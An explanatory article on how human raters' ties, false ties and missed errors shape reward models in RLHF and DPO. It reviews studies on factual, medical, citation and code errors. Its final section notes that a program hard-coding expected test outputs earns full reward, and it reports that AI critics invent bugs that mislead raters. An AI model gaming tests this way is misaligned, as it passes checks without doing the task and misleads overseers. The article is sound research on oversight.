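# Outputs that human raters cannot tell apart, and what reward models learn from those ties

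## How do people's choices become a reward, and where do ties come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers show a person, the rater, two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices so that it can score any output, and then train the original model to produce outputs that score well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. They were interested in tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it. OpenAI, Meta and others have since used the method to turn language models into assistants.

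The method relies entirely on raters' choices, but raters do not always see a difference between two outputs. Sometimes the outputs are equally good. In other cases the rater overlooks a difference that matters, such as a wrong date in a history answer or a bug in a program. A tie is a pair for which the rater declares no preference, or would declare none if the labelling form allowed it. A false tie is a tie between outputs that differ in a way that matters.

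### One pair, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and one output gives the correct year, 1869, in a plain sentence, while the other gives 1896 in a fluent paragraph about the canal's construction. A rater who does not look up the date may well find both answers acceptable and, if forced to choose, pick the more detailed one.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe the usual way to train a model from such choices. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers to produce the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a model that produces outputs). The reference policy answers each prompt twice, raters choose one output, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected outputs as a preference pair. The pair does not record why the rater chose that output or how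 closely the rater looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that these labels are judgements rather than ground truth, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

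$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, raters should choose each output half the time. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, points out that at a margin of 1 they should choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. At a margin of 3, the figure is 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in points predicting how likely the higher-rated player is to win.

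Developers usually build the reward model from the language model itself, swapping the last layer for one that yields a single number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen output's score rises above the other's. If many raters judge the same pair and a fraction $q$ of them choose $y_1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(q/(1-q))$, which is 0 for an even split and about 1 for a split of 73 to 27. Only margins count. Adding ten points to every output for a prompt would change no prediction.

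The developers then train the policy, which starts out as a copy of the reference policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's spread of outputs has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that term the policy could drift towards outputs unlike any that raters judged, where the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

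$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy, $\pi^{*}$, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The odds between two outputs therefore change by a factor of exp(margin/$\beta$). A 62 to 38 split among raters corresponds to a margin of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by about 148. Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows how a modest preference in the labels can cause a large shift in the policy.

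Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves the same formula for the reward. The result is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

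### What a tie can mean

The standard Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, neither of them a tie, though statisticians have extended it to include one. Close pairs are still common because both outputs often come from the same policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF on text, reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. The researchers agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. A rater can have no preference for several quite different reasons.

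The two outputs may be equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine; one output asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. In a forced choice, the rater must name a winner. If nothing else influences the rater, the pick is random, so the labels split evenly over many such pairs and the best margin is zero, which is correct.

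Liu and colleagues chose that example because the average margin from ten reward models was nearly zero. But a margin near zero may only mean that the reward models did not detect a difference that people can see. Most readers would see a difference in another pair that passed this test, about *Oliver Twist*, where one output lists themes that scholars have found in the book and the other rambles about homelessness and the wish to give children a good life.

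One output may also be better by an amount too small to notice, in which case a single wrong choice does little harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of an unnoticeable difference to the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who in 1967 assumed that each judge has a "threshold of sensory perception" and declares a tie whenever the difference falls below it. If raters who are forced to choose then choose at random, their labels put the margin at zero when it is really small and positive. Liu and colleagues proved that such random choices shrink the margins that the reward model learns. If the raters instead perceive the difference faintly and split 52 to 48, enough labels will show which output is better.

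A false tie feels the same to the rater as a real one but does more harm. In the Suez pair, one answer is wrong by 27 years, so the margin ought to be large. If the rater is forced to choose, something other than the date decides the choice, and the label carries the same weight as one from a rater who checked. A tie button would not fix this, because the rater would sincerely record the two answers as equal. Developers met this problem early. *WebGPT* suggests that its system invented fewer plausible-looking falsehoods than its predecessor, but does not test this directly, because labelers had trouble spotting the subtle ones.

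Sometimes a rater sees every difference between two outputs but cannot decide which differences matter more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, prints the rules that its raters followed when they evaluated the finished models. If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to ask which would more likely hurt the user, and mark a tie if the task did not make that clear. A slight improvement to one output would settle a choice between two equal outputs, but here the rater would still be unable to choose. A forced choice makes the rater decide how much each merit counts against the others, and the rater may decide differently for the next pair. No set of scores can reproduce choices that form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. *From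 RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, notes that people can choose this way when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

The data can also contain a tie that no individual rater felt. Suppose half the raters want a short answer about the canal and half want the history. Each has a clear preference, and a forced choice records it, but the votes cancel, so the best margin is zero, just as it is for two outputs that everyone finds equal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each label as a draw from a population of raters who may each have their own reward function. Pooling the draws does not yield a neutral "human preference", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, and DPO has the same problem.

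Raters often disagree in this way. InstructGPT's training raters agreed about 73% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and traced most cases to underspecified tasks or response style rather than random error. Pairwise choices alone cannot show which types of rater produced an even split. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identifying those types requires rankings of three or more outputs, and distinguishing a divided population from a false tie requires information from outside the choices.

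### Why "cannot tell apart" does not sort outputs into groups

A person may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still see one between A and C. The utility theory of the 1950s generally assumed that this could not happen, so that options fell into classes of equals. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption. In a semiorder, a person prefers one option to another only when its value is higher by at least a just noticeable difference.

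Let A, B and C have qualities 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and let the threshold be 1. A and B differ by 0.6, as do B and C, so both pairs tie. A and C differ by 1.2, so C beats A. Luce illustrated this with a row of 401 cups of coffee whose sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but many people firmly prefer one end of the row to the other.

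A fixed cut-off simplifies real perception, because the same person, given the same two stimuli, doesn't always answer the same way. Some psychologists therefore define a match as the point at which the answers split evenly, and argue that matching in this sense is transitive after all. Luce himself offered a second theory in 1959. Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, explains that people in the 1956 model cannot distinguish options that lie close together, while in the 1959 model they distinguish them with errors. The Bradley–Terry formula belongs with the later theory. It allows exact indifference only between equal rewards, so indifference is transitive.

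A reward model may therefore have to fit transitive scores to ties that are not transitive. Suppose raters compare A, B and C above, each pair equally often, tossing a fair coin on the two ties and always choosing C over A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then about 0 for A, 0.76 for B and 1.51 for C, which is the right order, although no rater could tell B from either of the others. Now suppose that raters break the ties by style, and that A is the most polished and C the least. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward no longer reflects even the difference that raters saw between A and C.

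An indistinguishability class is a set of outputs that raters treat as the same, although the outputs may differ in quality. Sorting outputs into these classes assumes that "treated as the same" is transitive: if raters treat A and B as the same, and B and C as the same, they also treat A and C as the same. By Luce's argument, it need not be. The classes are a reasonable simplification when raters don't perceive the difference at all. For example, if nobody checks the date, otherwise identical answers that give 1869, 1876 and 1896 all look alike, and adding up small differences doesn't make the error visible. The simplification is poor for graded qualities such as clarity, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

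Some labelling forms don't let raters record every tie they see. The interface in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had raters sort between four and nine outputs into ranks from best to worst, and encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. Outputs in the same rank count as tied, so a rater who can tell A from C, but can't tell B from either, still has to rank B apart from at least one of them.

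### How large datasets have treated ties

The early projects kept ties in their training data. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Raters could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted an "equally good" pair as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that raters could not compare. They noted that ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as ties were not too common. *WebGPT* also let raters call two answers equally good and trained on each tie as a 50% label.

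As preference datasets grew, raters were forced to choose. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in which raters had to pick a winner and mark how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". On held-out helpfulness pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the rater 81% of the time when the winner was marked "significantly better". Agreement fell to 68% and 61% at the next two levels and 55% at the lowest; guessing would give 50%. The share of "unsure" pairs rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Meta says this happened because its models had improved and raters were now choosing between two equally good responses. The ratings can't establish that, because a rater who misses an error in a polished answer marks the pair the same way.

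A year later, Meta excluded close pairs because, as Chen and colleagues recount, DPO requires a clear preference. The developers of Llama 3 trained it only on pairs whose chosen response raters had marked as better or significantly better. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese model family, avoided close pairs by sampling several outputs and pairing the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. For training on images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes using language models to insert errors into good answers and treating the damaged versions as the rejected outputs, so the labels did not depend on anyone noticing the errors. Human datasets that record ties had become so scarce that Liu and colleagues had language models label the ties for their experiments.

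*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, contains ties, but many come from averaging. Three to five raters score each pair, and the paper takes the three scores that agree most, averages them and rounds to a whole number. If two raters slightly prefer one output and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point and the pair becomes a tie. The paper discards pairs whose three scores still differ by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. This process can therefore drop a lone rater who spots an error as an outlier, and it keeps pairs where every rater missed the error.

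## Which factual errors do raters miss?

To measure how often raters overlook errors, researchers need outputs with known errors, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the errors. In a 2023 experiment, crowd workers and experts compared machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

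The researchers then had raters score each quality separately, including accuracy. This significantly improved the ratings from language models, especially on accuracy, but not those from crowd workers. The crowd workers more likely missed the errors than noticed them and cared more about fluency, since a separate question about accuracy should have brought out any errors they had noticed.

A rater who lets an error through may never have checked the claim, may have checked it and failed to find the mistake, or may have seen the mistake and given it little weight. In the first two cases, the rater has a blind spot, which is a kind of difference that matters but that the rater systematically fails to detect. In the third case, the label correctly reflects the rater's preference.

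If a study only asks raters to choose the better output, their choices don't show which of the three cases applies. Asking them to mark errors makes the weight they give each error matter much less, because they can mark an error they think is trivial. Recording whether raters open a source separates those who never check from those who check but miss the error. To isolate the effect of weight, researchers can tell raters which statements are false.

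### Choosing between two answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini write two answers, most about five sentences long, to each of 100 prompts. In one answer of each pair, they changed one to three facts, such as a number, name or date, and tried to leave the style alone. In one pair, the correct answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys and the other gives it nine. Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they did choose, they chose the more accurate answer 77% of the time.

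Overall, raters favoured the accurate answer in about 63% of judgements, favoured the altered one in 19% and declared a tie in 18%. If raters who missed the errors but did not declare a tie picked at random, they would have been right as often as wrong, so another 19% of judgements would have been right by chance. Raters would then have detected the difference in 44% of judgements and missed it in more than half. For each false tie, about two more missed errors would have been recorded as preferences. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and some raters may have seen the error but preferred the altered answer anyway.

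Errors that nobody planted also have little effect on people's choices. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, list the errors in each answer by severity and rate properties such as clarity and politeness. They then estimated how much each property moved the vote when everything else was equal:

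| Answer has fewer | Users chose it | GPT-4-Turbo chose it |
|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 63% | 76% |
| moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| minor errors | 49% | 50% |

In Bradley–Terry terms, an answer with a greater number of severe errors than the other received about half a point less reward, while extra minor errors made no difference. These figures are averages across subjects. On questions of knowledge, users favoured the absence of severe errors above every other property, but on requests for advice they most favoured rich information, length and good formatting.

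The comparison is biased in favor of GPT-4-Turbo because it chose between answers using only errors that it could find itself. Users may have reacted to errors that it missed, or rightly ignored some that it listed wrongly. When four of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the errors it had listed. Li and colleagues also excluded all tie votes, which probably removed many of the pairs in which users noticed nothing. The votes also do not show whether users overlooked the minor errors or tolerated them.

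### When raters know what is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested which answers people prefer when errors are pointed out to them. They recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, workers saw two versions of the same ChatGPT answer, one with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out, and the other with no marks. Sixty percent preferred the unmarked version. That share fell to 51% when workers afterwards had to say whether a sentence was true and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

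Other workers chose between two answers about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One answer stated that ChatGPT didn't know about it, and the instructions said that the other was false. About 70% chose the false answer, and the extra question about truth barely changed that share. Yet in every experiment, participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident but inaccurate ones.

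The experiment with crossed-out text is weak evidence about how raters judge truth, because both versions contain the same false statements and participants often said the unmarked one looked neater. Participants' preference for a confident falsehood over "I don't know" is a better example of an error that people see but give little weight, though some participants may not have been paying attention. About a quarter of those who picked the marked version and then had to classify one of its sentences got it wrong, even though the formatting showed the answer.

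### Specialists and long answers

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, raters judge accuracy directly, so they are much less likely to miss an error because they gave accuracy little weight. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 of these answers, they had instructed the model to insert an error. Six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts reviewed the answers. They first rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. The researchers and students had to find at least one trustworthy source per answer, but could skip an answer if about ten minutes of searching turned up nothing useful. The medical experts could rely on what they already knew.

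To find out what these reviewers had missed, Cecil and Freedman combined the errors the reviewers had marked with errors suggested by GPT-5, then sent the disputed sections to a second set of medical experts and to fact checkers. An individual reviewer caught only about a fifth of the errors by either group's verdicts. According to the second set of experts, the AI researchers caught 37% of the errors, the students 22% and the original medical experts 12%.

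Cecil and Freedman suggest that the medical experts may have done worst because they did not have to look anything up, though the three groups also reviewed different answers. But the AI researchers, who did have to search, still missed nearly two thirds of the errors. One source per answer is not much when answers averaged eight sections, so most individual claims probably went unchecked in all three groups.

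Some of these misses reflect different standards. The second set of experts read comments from the reviewers and GPT-5 before deciding, and could count invented references as errors, whereas the first reviewers did not have to check references. When two of the second experts judged the same section, they reached the same verdict 81% of the time. But not all of the disputed errors were trivial. Before reading any comments, these experts marked 35% of the sections they judged as containing an error that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

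Ratings of whole answers matter most for preference data, because a rater who compares two outputs also judges each as a whole. Most of the longer answers that reviewers gave the top accuracy rating had an error in at least one section, and some had errors in more than half of their sections. Specialists also missed errors in MedExpert, an existing dataset in which they had marked errors in answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman took 65 sections that the specialists had passed and GPT-5 had flagged, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them.

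*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave its raters better conditions. The raters were PhD-level specialists, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in the field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received a long AI-written report on each, and kept the three reports they felt surest about. A quarter of the claims they then judged were hidden tests with gold labels, which are judgements of correctness from a more reliable source than the rater. The researchers made most of these test claims by altering sentences in the reports, for instance by misattributing a citation, reversing cause and effect, or extending a finding to a field it did not cover. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

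The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were unsupported, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. Depending on how many supported claims they misjudged, the specialists must have got between a quarter and a half of the unsupported ones wrong. Because they had the knowledge and the motive to check, this is better evidence than most studies offer that raters can check a claim and still miss the error, although Huang and colleagues did not report how long each specialist spent on a claim.

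The specialists did much better when they did not have to find the evidence themselves. Huang and colleagues showed them verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents, and over four rounds the specialists' accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the claims again, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also suggests that finding the evidence is the hard part. When two more annotators received each claim with the passage the first annotator had used, all three agreed on 94% of 50 claims. Finding and judging the evidence cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking a pair of answers with twenty claims each would cost $300.

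AI assistance can mislead raters as well as help them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They found that raters corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance tested, even when overall accuracy rose.

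### Summaries, clinical notes and citations

Raters also miss errors in summaries, which should be easier to check because the source text contains everything they need. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) revisits a set of summaries in which annotators had already described the errors. After expert annotators reviewed further candidates from a language model, the total rose from 1,627 errors to 2,131, so the original annotations had missed about a quarter of the final list. Annotators may also notice different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts. Even when any overlap between the marked passages counted as a match, their agreement was only 0.34 on one set and 0.28 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

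Omissions are hard to catch because no sentence in the output looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, gathers the published figures for human readers. In one study, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document still caught only 50.4% of omissions, because a reader has to notice that something is absent before looking for it. The paper treats that figure as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 62% of missing words, but a missing word is easier to notice because the sentence around it can reveal the gap.

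Few readers seem to use the citations that are meant to make checking quick. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded their mouse activity. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. On ChatGPT, where they checked most, the click rate was about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above four out of five. The mouse data are direct evidence of raters not checking, which most studies have to infer. But the sample is tiny, and students who ignored a reference may have already known the answer.

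Experienced readers admit to the same habit. In a survey of 30 peer reviewers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected that a reference was fake. A user quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) normally reads through the results and looks up only what "seems off". This is a sensible way to save time and it catches implausible errors, but a wrong year in an otherwise convincing history answer doesn't seem off, so the reader has no reason to check it.

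Even readers who open a bad citation may not penalize the answer for it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) attached random citations to some chatbot answers and recorded when participants checked them. More checking was associated with lower trust. But when participants checked an answer's random citations, they still trusted it about as much as an answer with no citations.

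### Do people miss fewer errors from newer models?

The studies from 2025 and 2026 used better models than the early studies did, and people still missed many errors. The medical answers in Cecil and Freedman's study were generated by GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which were current in 2025, but stronger ones have since replaced them. The studies differ too much in their tasks and raters to show whether people now catch a larger or smaller share of errors.

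Rarer errors can be harder to catch even when raters are just as careful. Suppose a rater checks two randomly chosen claims in an answer that makes twenty. If five claims are wrong, the rater has a 45% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, as might happen with a better model, the chance is 10%. The better model produces fewer flawed answers, but the rater misses a larger share of them. Raters who check only suspicious-looking claims will miss even more if the remaining errors are also the more plausible ones.

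*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some evidence that people miss subtle errors more often than other errors. Clinicians could use or ignore AI-written drafts of replies to patients, and a language-model pipeline counted the errors. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, against a baseline of 0.69, so clinicians were good at avoiding bad drafts. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors that remained, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse, and not considering other diagnoses.

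## Do raters notice when code is wrong?

Checking a medical claim can take an expert a long search, and two experts may still disagree. Code is easier to grade because a computer can run it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A thorough set of tests, called a test suite, can supply a gold label without anyone reading the program. These labels can be very reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 repaired programs that had passed strong test suites but differed from the known solution, and found that only four were wrong.

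A person who reads the same program will usually try just a few simple cases. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use the example of a Python function that should make a list of n empty lists. Program A below is correct and program B has a bug:

```python
def program_a(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

def program_b(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

| Test | Program A | Program B |
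|---|---|---|
| Make 0 lists | `[]` | `[]` |
| Make 3 lists | `[[], [], []]` | `[[], [], []]` |
| Make 2 lists, then add the number 1 to the first | `[[1], []]` | `[[1], [1]]` |

Program B makes a single list and repeats it n times, so anything added to one entry appears in all of them. If someone used it to store a week's appointments, Monday's dentist visit would appear on every other day too. Yet the programs tie on the first two tests, the ones a hurried reader would probably try.

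### What did OpenAI's contractors miss?

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs like this one into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors also described each bug, so the researchers knew what a reviewer ought to find. Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code, consult reference manuals or decline the task.

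Two AI critics based on GPT-4 reviewed the same code. One was ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, and the other was CriticGPT, trained with RLHF to find problems in code. Both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart without printed percentages. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone. In blind comparisons, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

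The choice of bugs did not favour the AI critics, because the contractors who inserted them were supposed to keep only bugs that a critic missed at least once in three tries. CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, but ChatGPT was not and still did better than people. But the inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than those raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of ordinary bugs people miss.

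McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and found that they had missed so much mainly because they made fewer comments than the critics, despite the fifty minutes. Some of the bugs were also difficult, and the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Their whole task was to find problems, so the misses can't be explained by raters noticing a bug but caring more about style. Raters who compare two answers in less time and must also weigh other qualities would probably miss more.

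The critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial things much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT did both less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than unassisted contractors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented bugs sometimes led trainers to label answers wrongly. A critic can therefore lead raters to prefer one answer when the two are really tied.

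Current models miss few bugs in short pieces of code, but they still raise false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more detailed instructions can make false alarms more common because they push models towards finding fault.

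### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

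The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were more likely to be flawed, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some contractors. But the audit found hundreds of errors in real training data. It also suggests that having a second person review an answer is a weak check, since the second person often misses the same things as the first.

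A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to a preference pair with a gold label. The researchers sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems and ran tests to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and on some sets of problems they struggled to tell passing solutions from failing ones. An early AI critic did not help significantly.

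### Can programmers do better if they run the code?

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person on the question site Stack Overflow. Unlike the raters in the competition experiment, who could only read, all 12 copied or tested code from at least one answer, and many searched the web or read documentation. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

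The 12 raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of pairs, and 77% of those answers were incorrect. Ten raters said they looked mainly for correctness, so they probably missed many of the errors rather than tolerating them. Seven said that logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had convinced them. The sample is small, and the free version of ChatGPT at the time ran on GPT-3.5, which made many more mistakes than today's models.

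*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which tested whether programmers do better with something shorter than a whole program. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, who saw short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases.

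In the most lopsided case, only 10% of the programmers who saw an incorrect assertion noticed the error. The function returned the elements two lists had in common, each listed once, but the assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would reject some correct results. Across the experiment, programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who rightly rejected one took 123. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy. Plain English explanations didn't help overall, and those that left out a condition made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

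These figures also give a rough idea of how often a comparison would end in a tie. Suppose a programmer judges one correct and one incorrect assertion independently, at the average rates. The programmer would give both the same verdict about half the time, favour the correct assertion 36% of the time and favour the incorrect one 13% of the time. Seeing the two side by side might help, because the difference between them would show which part to check.

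### Security flaws and code that nobody reads closely

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because the program can seem to do everything the user asked for. In another of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a user wants a function that opens only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`, so it also opens files in a folder called `/safedir-private`. If the user tries one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, the function appears to work.

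Reviewers are much more likely to notice such flaws when they are looking for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it matched the flaws in the code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises earlier experiments in which several developers missed a common, easy-to-detect vulnerability, but many of them could find it once they knew one was present. These developers had the necessary knowledge, so changing the labelling instructions might help raters catch some of these flaws, but it would not help with bugs that raters lack the knowledge to find.

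Using an AI assistant may also make people less wary. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Outside experiments, much AI-written code gets no human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, on the hosting site GitHub. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61% received no review and only 16% had a human reviewer. This may be due more to the projects than to AI, because in projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, about 30% of each had a human reviewer.

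In these mixed projects, however, 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Many of the other comments may not reflect close reading either, because Duma and colleagues counted remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. A developer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

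Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, software engineers looked longer at code with an AI label but did not review it more thoroughly.

### Tests as judges

People judge code slowly and unreliably, so developers now get much of the training signal from automatic checks. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI relies on such checks when it trains models to write code. They prefer checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if some alarms are false. Tests are a common automatic check, but a small test suite misses some mistakes.

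Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. If the suite contains only the first two tests in the table above, programs A and B both earn 1. The reward margin between them is 0, which is a false tie even though no human rater is involved. Any other program that passes both tests also earns 1, including one that stores the expected answers for 0 and 3 and returns nothing useful for any other number.

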